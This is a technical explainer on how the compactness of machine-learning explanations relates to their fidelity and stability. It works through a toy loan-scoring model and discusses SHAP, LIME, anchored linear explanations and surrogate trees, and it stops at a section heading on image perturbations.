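# Explanation compactness and its effect on fidelity and stability

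## What compactness, fidelity and stability measure

A modern machine-learning model makes decisions using thousands, millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give the reasons in a form people can use. An explanation might be a list of the input features that drove one prediction, a few if-then rules that imitate the model, a diagram of internal components, or a paragraph of text. Researchers mostly want explanations to be short, because people can absorb only a limited amount of information.

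Short explanations leave things out, so they may have lower fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the model, or lower stability, which is how little it changes when it should stay the same. This concern is reasonable but vague, because compactness, fidelity and stability are each measured in several ways in the literature, and these measures do not all change in the same direction when a list of features gets shorter.

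### What an explanation is

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. Reasoning here means how the model gets from a particular input to a particular output, functioning means its internal workings, and behaviour means which outputs go with which inputs. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation covers the whole model.

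A toy model helps, since anyone can check an explanation against it. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants between 0 and 1 from four yes-or-no facts: a steady income, a guarantor, a clean payment record and home ownership. An applicant with an income or a guarantor gets 0.6, and having both earns nothing extra on that count. The income then adds 0.1, the record 0.2 and the home 0.1. With each fact worth 1 or 0,

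$$f = 0.6\max(\text{income}, \text{guarantor}) + 0.1\,\text{income} + 0.2\,\text{record} + 0.1\,\text{home}.$$

The bank lends at 0.5 or above.

Ann, an applicant with all four facts, scores 1.0. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. One standard way to calculate these scores is the Shapley value, the basis of the widely used method SHAP. The calculation starts from an applicant with none of the four facts, adds Ann's facts one at a time, and averages how much each one raises the score over all possible orders. Her income raises the score by 0.7 if it comes before the guarantor and by 0.1 if it comes after, so it gets 0.4. The guarantor adds 0.6 if it comes before her income and nothing if it comes after, so it gets 0.3. The record gets 0.2 and the home 0.1. These four numbers are a local explanation of Ann's result.

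A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one, either near one input or everywhere. "Approve anyone with a steady income" is a crude surrogate for the bank's lending decisions, and it is global because it applies to every applicant. Surrogate and attribution methods overlap in practice. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LIME, which builds a small surrogate around one input and then derives attribution scores from it.

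### Five properties out of twelve

Most work on this subject uses definitions from the review by Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020, found 606 papers, and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model. Of those, 312 introduced a new method. The review covers explainable AI in general, including models for text, tables, graphs and images, and prototype-based image classifiers are only one of the many families it includes.

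Nauta and colleagues distilled from the conceptual literature twelve properties of a good explanation, all with names that begin with "Co". Five are relevant to an explanation's length.

Compactness is the size of the explanation. Correctness is whether the explanation is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the model the explanation covers ("the whole truth"), which includes both how much of the internal reasoning it describes and how well it accounts for the model's outputs. An explanation of an image classifier that marks one relevant pixel might be correct but is probably not complete with respect to the output. An explanation that marks the entire image includes everything that produced the output, but probably gets the importance of individual pixels wrong.

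The other two, consistency and continuity, concern change. Consistency, or more plainly "rerun stability", means that identical inputs get identical explanations. In practice, this depends on whether the method is deterministic and whether two models with the same outputs (the same architecture trained from two random seeds, say) get the same explanation. Continuity, or "input stability", means that similar inputs get similar explanations, as long as the model responds to them in nearly the same way. The newer review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which draws on 362 publications, makes the same distinction.

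Nauta and colleagues only briefly discuss how the properties relate to one another. They write that high completeness is desirable but "should be balanced with compactness and correctness". In their discussion, they add that completeness and compactness might be direct opposites, that no method is likely to do well on all twelve properties, and that developers will have to make trade-offs and justify them. They also cite Herman's proposal to get the content right first and then simplify it for the reader.

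All of that is argument, because the review catalogues how researchers evaluate explanations and doesn't measure any trade-off between length and anything else. There was probably little evidence to collect, since a third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing, and most of the papers that did measure something measured only one or two of the twelve properties. A paper that reports only the size of its explanations cannot show how size affects the other properties.

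### Three ways to measure size

The obvious way to measure the compactness of an attribution or a linear surrogate is to count its nonzero scores or coefficients. Ann's attribution has four. Rules can be counted in several ways. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the formulas behind these properties, lists the number of rules, the number of conditions in the widest rule and the total number of conditions as separate measures. A set of three rules with ten conditions each is compact by the first measure but not by the other two.

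A count treats a score of 0.4 and a score of 0.001 alike. Entropy does not. Divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives every feature its share $p_i$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has a 100% share and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ for $K$ features, when all shares are equal. Ann's explanation has an entropy of 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features, so it is spread almost evenly across them.

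The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of incomes, runs the other way: high means concentrated. With the shares in ascending order, $p_{(1)}$ the smallest,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{(k)}\,\frac{K-k+\tfrac12}{K}.$$

Equal shares give 0, and a single feature that holds everything gives $1 - 1/K$. Ann's attribution comes to 0.25.

These measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more compact. Ann's attribution, cut to its top two features, has a count of 2, an entropy of 0.68 and a Gini index of 0.54. An attribution for another prediction, with one score of 0.97 and three of 0.01, has a count of 4, an entropy of 0.17 and a Gini index of 0.72. The first is more compact by count, but the second is more compact by the other two measures. It isn't obvious which one a human reader would find more compact. Subhash and colleagues, who define compactness as the mental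 effort an explanation demands, note that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex.

Some measures of size also depend on fidelity, so plotting them against fidelity partly compares fidelity with itself. Nauta and colleagues report that several authors measure compactness by deleting features from the input, most important first, and counting how many deletions it takes to change the model's decision. For Ann the answer is two, since the bank would still lend to her without the income but not without both income and guarantor. Effective complexity, a similar measure, is the smallest number of features that keeps the model's error within a tolerance.

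### Four tests of fidelity

Two of the most common formulas check a list of features by editing the input. Keep only the $k$ features at the top of the list, set the rest to a baseline value, and see how far the output moves:

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{top } k \text{ only}})| .$$

A small gap means that the listed features alone reproduce the output. Or do the opposite, remove the top $k$ and keep the rest:

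$$\text{comprehensiveness} = |f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top } k})| .$$

A large value is good here because it means the list contains what the output depended on. Subhash and colleagues trace both measures to DeYoung and colleagues (2019), and they warn that the choice of baseline has a significant effect on the result. The baseline in the toy model is "no", but a pixel or a blood pressure reading has no such natural baseline.

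Adding an entry to an explanation can change its comprehensiveness without changing its sufficiency gap, even though the two formulas look symmetrical. Suppose Ann's explanation lists only her income. Keeping only her income gives a score of 0.7, so the sufficiency gap is 0.3. Removing only her income leaves a score of 0.9, because the guarantor compensates for it, so comprehensiveness is 0.1. Adding the guarantor to the list leaves the sufficiency gap at 0.3 but raises comprehensiveness to 0.7. Nauta and colleagues put both kinds of test under completeness of output. Because the results can differ this much, sufficiency should have its own name, and "completeness" should refer only to how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for.

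For surrogates the usual measure is the average disagreement with the model over a set of inputs $X$:

$$\text{surrogate error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} L\big(f(x), g(x)\big),$$

where $g$ is the surrogate and $L$ is some penalty for a mismatch, for instance 1 for a different decision and 0 for the same one. There are sixteen possible applicants. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income" goes wrong on the four who have a guarantor and no income, an error of 0.25. The rule "approve anyone with a steady income or a guarantor" has an error of zero, and no third condition can improve on it. That holds for decisions. If the surrogate had to match the score itself, two conditions would not be enough, because the score also depends on the payment record and the home.

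Many authors call this last measure "fidelity" when it is expressed as a rate of agreement. Nauta and colleagues insist that it does not test correctness, although some papers present it as if it did. Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, one can construct another that gives the same output on every data instance but has arbitrarily manipulated attribution maps.

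One direct test of correctness is to delete one feature at a time and compare the drop in output with the feature's score. Ann's attribution does poorly on this test. Deleting her income lowers the output by 0.1, against a score of 0.4, and deleting the guarantor doesn't lower it at all, against a score of 0.3. The drops for the record and the home match their scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Across the four features, the correlation between score and drop is −0.32. Yet the same attribution passes another test perfectly, because its scores add up to 1.0, the full difference between Ann's result and that of an applicant with nothing. The two tests conflict because income and the guarantor are alternatives to each other. Subhash and colleagues note that any explanation that scores each feature separately will have this conflict when features act together.

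A short explanation that names only Ann's payment record and her home, with their scores, is exactly right by the deletion test. But it is close to useless for explaining why she got the loan, because with those two facts alone she would have got 0.3 and been refused.

### Two kinds of stability

For input stability, the formula that recurs most is maximum sensitivity. Look at all inputs $x'$ within a distance $r$ of the original, compute the explanation $E$ for each, and take the largest change:

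$$\text{maximum sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\| .$$

Subhash and colleagues also describe several related measures. One divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, so a low value also rules out sudden jumps close to $x$. Another averages over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum, so that one unusual neighbour does not determine the result.

Let the neighbourhood be everyone who differs from Ann in one fact. The neighbour whose explanation is farthest from hers, at a distance of 0.50, is an applicant without an income. But that applicant has a lower score, 0.9, and an explanation should change when the prediction does. Nauta and colleagues pass on the advice to check first that the model's output has stayed the same. Only one neighbour, Ben, meets that condition. He has everything Ann has except the guarantor, and he also scores 1.0. His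 attribution gives the income 0.7, the record 0.2 and the home 0.1, at a distance of 0.42 from Ann's.

When only the names on the list matter and not the scores, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap of the two lists, the number of features on both divided by the number of features on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity of two feature lists is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Ann's top two features are income and guarantor, and Ben's are income and record. The lists share one of three distinct features, so their similarity is 0.33.

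The same formula measures rerun stability if we compare two runs on one input instead of two inputs. Exact Shapley values require every possible order of the features, which is infeasible for a large model, so practical methods sample some orders at random. Suppose a run on Ann's case draws ten orders, and income comes before guarantor in four of them instead of an even five. Income then gets 0.34 and guarantor 0.36, so they swap the top two places.

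In each row of the summary table, Ann's explanation keeps its $k$ highest scores and the others are set to zero. Ben is her only neighbour with the same output, so the maximum sensitivity is the change from her explanation to his, with both cut the same way. At $k = 4$, Ben's explanation still has only three entries.

| Features kept (k) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Maximum sensitivity (low is good) | Jaccard overlap, Ann and Ben | Jaccard overlap, two runs on Ann |
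|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The one-feature list is the most stable of the four across similar applicants and the least stable across reruns. A paper that reported only one of these measures as "stability" would be accurate but would mislead readers about the other.

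A low stability figure is not always a fault. Ben has no guarantor, so the model relies more on his income, and an attribution that stayed the same would be misleading about him. Subhash and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may itself have to change fast, and that minimising sensitivity with no other constraint produces the same explanation for every input. They consider input stability an empty question for a global explanation, which does not depend on the input. Such an explanation may still vary between reruns.

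Rerun stability gets far less attention than fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity directly, and two measure consistency across repeated evaluations.

### One word, several quantities

Subhash and colleagues wrote their survey because papers use different names for the same property. What one paper calls robustness, another calls stability and a third may even call fidelity.

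"Completeness" has several meanings. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, an explanation is complete if it describes the whole truth about the model. In some work on attributions, the scores must add up to the exact change in the output. In a paper by Yeh and colleagues (2019) on explanations made of high-level concepts, completeness is the accuracy of predicting the label from the concepts alone divided by the original model's accuracy, with chance level subtracted from both. Subhash and colleagues judge that this ratio checks only whether anything important is missing, which makes it related to sufficiency. Cutting Ann's attribution to two entries breaks the rule that scores must add up, because 0.4 and 0.3 do not make 1.0. The same would happen with any model and any attribution unless the omitted scores cancel out, so a finding that "completeness falls as explanations shrink" may follow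 from the arithmetic alone.

"Consistency" has a similar problem. For Nauta and colleagues, it means that identical inputs should get identical explanations. For Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, it compares two models. If removing a feature lowers the first model's output more than the second's, the feature must get at least as high a score in the first. A method could satisfy that condition exactly and still give a different list on every run when it is approximated by sampling.

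Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) built a neural network that has the form of a linear model, but with coefficients that may vary from input to input. They measured how far those coefficients are from constant and introduced this as a measure of complexity. Subhash and colleagues observe that it actually measures sensitivity to changes in the input. A plot of it against another stability measure would therefore appear to relate complexity to stability, when both axes show stability.

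Even the survey uses "sufficiency" inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues pair it with the absence of false negatives (nothing important is missing) in one subsection and with the absence of false positives (nothing unimportant is included) in the next.

The claim that shorter explanations are less faithful is neither true nor false until we specify a measure of size, a measure of fidelity and a way of shortening. In Ann's case, cutting the explanation from two features to one leaves it exactly as sufficient but far less comprehensive. Cutting the bank's surrogate from two conditions to one raises the error from zero to a quarter. Reducing Ann's four scores to the two for her record and her home improves correctness by the deletion test, but removes nearly everything that explains the loan.

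Fidelity also has to be measured against something outside the explanation. Subhash and colleagues see no tension between fidelity and compactness when the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a short linear formula. The tension arises when the explanation covers less than the whole model, usually because the whole model is too complicated for anyone to follow.

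## What an explanation loses when features are left out

Two common methods limit an explanation to k features. One scores every feature and keeps only the k with the largest scores, as in the table of Ann's results. The other fits a new surrogate that may use only k features. The two methods lose different information, even though both produce a list of the same length.

### Cutting and refitting

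In the model $f = 3a + 2b$, the features $a$ and $b$ each have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.8. The explanation can include only one feature.

Cutting deletes $2b$ and leaves $3a$. The full output, $3a + 2b$, has a variance of $9 + 4 + 2\cdot3\cdot2\cdot0.8 = 22.6$, and the deleted part has a variance of 4. So $3a$ explains $1 - 4/22.6$, or 82%, of the variance.

Refitting uses least squares to find the multiple of $a$ closest to $f$ on average. Because $b$ tends to rise and fall with $a$, part of its effect can be predicted from $a$, and the coefficient becomes $3 + 2\cdot0.8 = 4.6$. The rest of $2b$ has a variance of $4(1 - 0.8^2) = 1.44$, so the refitted explanation accounts for 94% of the variance of $f$.

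The refitted explanation agrees better with the output, but its coefficient for $a$ is wrong about the model. If $a$ rises by one and $b$ stays fixed, the output rises by 3, not 4.6. The other 1.6 comes from $b$, which the explanation leaves out. The figure of 4.6 is correct as the average difference in output between inputs whose $a$ differs by one. The refitted version is therefore better for predicting the model's outputs on ordinary data, while the cut version is better for someone considering a change to $a$.

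How far the two methods diverge depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of a and b | Variance explained by 3a alone | Variance explained after refitting on a | Refitted coefficient (the model's is 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 94% | 4.6 |
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 3.0 |
| −0.8 | −18% | 58% | 1.4 |

The two methods give the same answer when the features are uncorrelated. With a correlation of −0.8, cutting does worse than having no explanation, because $b$ usually offsets $a$, and $3a$ alone predicts the output less accurately than always guessing the average.

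### LIME's objective, term by term

LIME, the local surrogate method from the previous section, refits. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of the prediction for an input $x$ as the surrogate that makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

$$\min_{g \in G}\,\big[\,L_x(f, g) + \Omega(g)\,\big].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate and $G$ is the family of candidates, which are linear models in the experiments. The surrogate works on a simplified input $z'$, a string of ones and zeros showing whether each word in a text or each patch of an image is present.

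The first term is the local error:

$$L_x(f, g) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

To compute it, LIME makes many variants $z$ of the input by deleting random words or greying out random patches, runs the model on each variant, and adds up the squared differences between the model's and the surrogate's outputs. It weights each squared difference by $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original, so nearby variants count more. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

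The second term, $\Omega(g)$, is the complexity penalty, which could be the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use a cruder penalty that is zero if $g$ has at most $K$ nonzero weights and infinite if it has more. The user picks $K$, and LIME reduces the error as far as it can within that limit. LIME therefore never exchanges a little fidelity for a little interpretability, although they call this a trade-off between the two. A recent review, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), puts a multiplier $\lambda$ in front of the simplicity term, which does allow a gradual exchange. But somebody then has to choose $\lambda$, and the data can't determine how much extra error is acceptable in return for one fewer feature.

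Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. It then recomputes the selected features' weights by ordinary least squares, the same refit as in the $3a + 2b$ example. The new weights absorb part of the omitted features' contribution whenever the selected and omitted features are correlated in the sample.

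The presences of different words are usually correlated in the text variants LIME generates, even if the words are unrelated in real texts. LIME draws at random how many words to keep as well as which ones, so a variant that contains one word is more likely to contain another. If the number kept is equally likely to be anything from none to all, the presences of any two words have a correlation of 1/3 before weighting. With that correlation, if the model were $3a + 2b$ on two word presences, a least-squares fit on $a$ alone with a constant term would give $a$ a coefficient of 3.67 instead of 3.

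In the LIME paper's fidelity experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, restricting the models to at most ten words per prediction. With $K = 10$, LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME selects the right words when its explanation can include all of them, but it doesn't show how much is lost when a ten-word explanation describes a model that uses two hundred. The experiment also didn't check the weights LIME gave the words. Ribeiro and colleagues kept $K$ constant and left other values to future work.

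The LIME paper acknowledges that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and it suggests showing users an estimate of the error. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate on five datasets as the explained neural network became more complex. The linear surrogate lost fidelity fastest, measured as the share of the network's local variance it explained ($R^2$). Ordinary decision trees also fell behind, because they divide the inputs with straight cuts along one feature at a time. The paper's own proposal, a tree with gradual splits, held up best. Some of LIME's error therefore comes from the linear form of its surrogate, and including more features (a larger $K$) would not remove it. However, the gradual tree is harder to read than a short list of weights.

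### Redundant features and unnatural inputs

The size of a deleted score is also a poor guide to what the explanation loses. If the model is "a OR b" and both features are 1, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5 by symmetry. Deleting $b$ removes half of the total score, but $a$ alone still produces an output of 1, so the sufficiency gap is zero. If the model is "a AND b", the scores are again 0.5 each, but $a$ alone produces an output of 0, so the same deletion leaves a sufficiency gap of 1.

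Scores from deleting one feature at a time are no better here. In the OR model, deleting either feature alone changes nothing, so both would score zero and a short list could omit both. Ribeiro and colleagues found this problem in practice with a baseline that selected important words by greedily removing those that contributed most to the prediction. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions, because changing a single feature in a tree often has no effect.

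Sufficiency still tends to improve as k grows, mainly because the test keeps the listed features and blanks the others, so each added feature makes the edited input more like the original. Once all the features are listed, the two inputs are identical and the gap is zero, even if the features were ranked at random. Improvement with k is therefore evidence in an explanation's favor only if it is faster than the improvement for a random ranking.

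There are exceptions along the way. If the model is $3a + 2b - 2c$ and all three features equal 1, the output is 3. Keeping only $a$ gives 3, a perfect match. Keeping $a$ and $b$ gives 5, and the gap goes from 0 to 2 before $c$ closes it again. Refitted surrogates have a firmer guarantee, because any surrogate with k features is also a surrogate with k + 1 features, one of which has a coefficient of zero. The lowest achievable error on the fitting sample can't rise with the budget. (LIME's Lasso shortcut may miss that lowest error.)

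Blanking features also creates inputs that do not occur in real data. If $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example, with their correlation of 0.8, follow a normal distribution, an input with $a = 2$ will typically have a $b$ of about 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Setting $b$ to its average of 0 moves it 2.7 standard deviations from its expected value. A formula like $3a + 2b$ still gives a sensible answer, but a neural network has had little or no training on such inputs, so its output may mean very little.

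This distorts the measurement most for short explanations, which leave the most features blank. A list may look insufficient partly because the model is responding to a strange input. Subhash and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2019) that exploits this weakness, in which a suitable choice of distribution for the edited inputs makes LIME and SHAP miss features that matter to the model. Other researchers average sufficiency over many list lengths to avoid choosing a single k arbitrarily, but the strangest inputs still count towards the average.

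### Anchored explanations

LIME minimises an average error over a neighbourhood, so the surrogate can be wrong about $x$ itself. For the OR model, with its four possible inputs equally weighted, the best linear fit is $0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b$. For the input with both features, this gives 1.25, which the model never outputs. The best fit on $a$ alone is $0.5 + 0.5a$, which gives the correct output of 1. The shorter surrogate is right about this prediction even though it explains only a third of the variance, while the longer one explains two thirds.

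*Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), builds its method around this issue. It converts every input to features with values of +1 or −1 and gives each feature a weight $w_i$. The explanation is anchored if the weighted features add up to exactly the model's output at $x$:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{x}).$$

In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a bank charges a customer 8% interest. An explanation is anchored if its weights add up to the prediction, so one with two features might attribute −3 points to her low debt ratio and +11 points to her short credit history. Ann's four Shapley scores satisfy a version of this condition, but her top two alone do not. Koriche and colleagues require an explanation to be anchored and to have at most k nonzero weights, counting any constant term.

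They measure two errors. The fidelity error is a surrogate error, the average of $\tfrac14(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} - f(\mathbf{z}))^2$ over random neighbours $\mathbf{z}$ of the input. The relevance error measures how far the model's outputs are from $f(x)$ on only those neighbours for which the explanation gives the same value as for $x$. For a yes-or-no classifier, it is the share of those neighbours that get a different decision from $x$. If the explanation of a loan approval lists income and debt ratio, and the bank refuses 2% of the applicants who match on both, the relevance error is 0.02. It would be zero if the listed features guaranteed the prediction. The relevance error is close to sufficiency, except that the unlisted features vary at random instead of being set to a blank value.

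Minimising the relevance error exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead and prove that, for anchored explanations,

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

Here a larger $\sigma$ means closer neighbours, and each feature keeps its original value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A random neighbour therefore matches $x$ on all k listed features with probability at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, and the explanation gives every such neighbour the value it gives $x$. Anchoring makes that value equal to $f(x)$, so any relevance error is already part of the fidelity error. Dividing by the probability shows that the relevance error is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the fidelity error. With k = 5 this multiplier is 4.8 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.3 at $\sigma = 3$. Since it grows with k, a longer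 explanation could in theory have a worse relevance error.

The experiments used neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, eight for classification and eight for regression, with between 12 and 1,652 features after conversion. Koriche and colleagues explained ten predictions per dataset and gave every method the same 5,000 neighbours. In the main comparison k was 5 and $\sigma$ was 1, which flips about 27% of the features in each neighbour. They computed anchored explanations with an exact solver, limited to two minutes, and with a fast approximation. The two gave nearly identical errors, so the table shows only the solver's. It covers half of the datasets, with errors measured on fresh neighbours.

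| Dataset | Features | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative | 23 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
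| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Student Performance | 69 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had lower fidelity error than the solver on 14 of the 16 datasets, but it had higher relevance error on 15 and tied on the other. Its relevance error was 1.3 times the solver's at the median. It also missed the model's output at $x$ in all 160 cases. Its average miss per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, on a scale where the two classes are 2 apart. LIME's fidelity advantage had a correlation of 0.92 with the size of its miss, so it achieves lower average error by being less accurate on the one prediction it is supposed to explain. A third method, MAPLE, cannot limit the length of its explanations and averaged 598 nonzero weights on the cancer dataset.

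Removing the solver's limit of five features gives some idea of how much the limit reduces fidelity. On the fitting sample, the fidelity error of the anchored explanations drops from 0.152 to 0.114 for Adult and from 0.018 to 0.003 for the cancer dataset. The improvement on the cancer dataset requires more than 1,400 nonzero weights, too many for a person to read.

Koriche and colleagues then varied k from 1 to 8 on four datasets. The relevance error of the anchored explanations fell with every added feature on all four, so the theoretical concern about longer lists was not confirmed. LIME's explanations, which are not anchored, had higher error at every k, by a factor of about 1.3 on California Housing and Student Performance and about 1.5 on Adult. On COMPAS, LIME's error did not fall steadily, and at k = 8 it was roughly four times that of the anchored explanations. Adding features did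 not close the gap, and neither did adding data, since anchored explanations fitted to 100 neighbours had lower relevance errors than LIME with 100,000 on all four datasets.

Koriche and colleagues credit anchoring for the difference, but its effect is probably indirect. The weights affect the relevance error only by determining which neighbours get the same value as $x$. Those are the neighbours that match $x$ on the listed features, unless some weights cancel out exactly, which should be rare with fitted decimals. LIME's higher error would then mean that it lists less informative features. Adjusting its weights afterwards to give the right total would not help, so the anchoring condition has to apply while the method is choosing the features.

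The size of the effect is uncertain because each dataset has only ten predictions and the errors vary widely. On COMPAS, the relevance errors are 0.070 ± 0.130 for the solver and 0.137 ± 0.239 for LIME. The neighbours are also unnatural, as described above. The conversion splits a numerical attribute such as income into four brackets, one feature each, and the sampling flips each feature independently. At $\sigma = 1$, about 60% of the neighbours therefore have no income bracket or several. Koriche and colleagues leave two changes for future work: sampling that follows the real data, and a budget that counts attributes instead of brackets.

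### Trees and rule sets for the whole model

A global surrogate has to match the model everywhere, which takes more space. An early example, TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), approximates a model with a single decision tree. Its splits are "m-of-n" conditions, such as "at least two of these three facts are true". An ordinary tree needs five splits to express that condition. A TREPAN tree can therefore have far fewer splits than an equivalent ordinary tree, but the difference is smaller if we count the facts a reader has to check.

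Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Subhash and colleagues present the 2017 paper's measure of disagreement as a count, taken rule by rule, of the inputs to which the surrogate assigns a different class from the model. An empty set of rules therefore has zero disagreement, and deleting a rule can easily lower the count. Because the count only reflects whether the rules are correct about the inputs they cover, it needs to be paired with a separate measure of how many inputs that is, or the shortest rule set will always score best.

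In *ReasonX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that answers questions about a model by reasoning over a surrogate tree. They assume the tree has high fidelity, and the answers hold for the model only if it does. They also note that a tree is easy to understand unless it is large. But a large tree can still give short explanations of individual predictions. Each explanation is the path from the root to a leaf, so a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves but never needs more than eight conditions to explain one prediction. Each leaf also has its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the model gives the same answer as the tree for cases in that leaf, and a user could see that figure next to the rule.

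Another approach is to fix the fidelity and let the size vary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns an ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs on every input. The size of that tree depends on the ensemble, so it may be too large for a reader to take in. The tree is also hard to compute. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

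An approximate surrogate can score high on agreement with the model and still omit something important. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how much of the output of regression networks a linear surrogate could reproduce, on synthetic and real datasets. Some surrogates matched their network closely but failed to reproduce its gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A network beats linear regression through the part of its output that a linear formula cannot express. That part may be only a few percent of the variance, so a surrogate that explains 94% of the variance can still leave it out.

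## Why a short list of features can change between runs

Two things usually cause a short list of features to change between two runs, or between two similar inputs that the model treats alike. Either the size budget k keeps one of two features with nearly equal scores and drops the other, or the method has to choose between two features that carry nearly the same information.

### Near-ties at the cut

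Suppose four features have scores of 0.40, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.05, and each score can move by up to 0.01 in either direction. The top-1 list can't change, because the highest score will be at least 0.39 and the next at most 0.32. The top-3 list can't change either. The top-2 list can, because the second score may fall to 0.30 while the third rises to 0.31.

To get a general rule, let $s_k$ be the lowest score on the list, $s_{k+1}$ the highest score off it, and $\varepsilon$ the most that any score can move. After the movement, every listed feature still has at least $s_k - \varepsilon$, and every unlisted feature has at most $s_{k+1} + \varepsilon$. The list is therefore safe if

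$$s_k - s_{k+1} > 2\varepsilon .$$

The list can change if the gap is smaller than $2\varepsilon$ and the scores move independently. In the example, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.02, and the gaps after the first, second and third scores are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.25.

Stability depends on where the gaps are, so a list can become safe, unsafe and safe again as k grows. This applies to both input stability and rerun stability, because the rule holds whatever makes the scores move.

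If some scores move more than others, $2\varepsilon$ is replaced by the sum of the two features' own movements. In Ann's loan application, income and guarantor have scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and each moved by 0.06 in the run with ten sampled orders. Their combined movement of 0.12 was larger than the gap of 0.1, and they swapped places. The gap between the guarantor and the payment record is also 0.1, but the record adds 0.2 in every order, so its score never moves. Their combined movement was therefore 0.06, less than the gap, and the same two features stayed in the top 2.

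The way overlap is measured can also make short lists look less stable. Replacing one feature in a list of k gives a Jaccard overlap of $(k-1)/(k+1)$ between the old and new lists, which is 0 for k = 1, 0.33 for k = 2 and 0.82 for k = 10. Long lists also overlap more by chance, because two random lists of k features out of d share $k^2/d$ features on average. A rise in Jaccard overlap with k may therefore be due entirely to the measure rather than the explanation method.

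Sometimes it is enough to know that most of a list will stay the same. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives such a guarantee for heatmaps, which score each pixel of an image. To certify that at least 900 of the top 1,000 pixels will stay in the top 1,000, it compares the 900th score with the 1,100th. This extends the gap rule. If fewer than 900 stayed, at least 101 other pixels would have entered the top 1,000. At least one of them would have come from below 1,100th place and would now outscore a pixel from the original top 900. The guarantee applies to heatmaps averaged over many noisy copies of the image, because averaging limits how far the scores can move.

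### Small changes to an image

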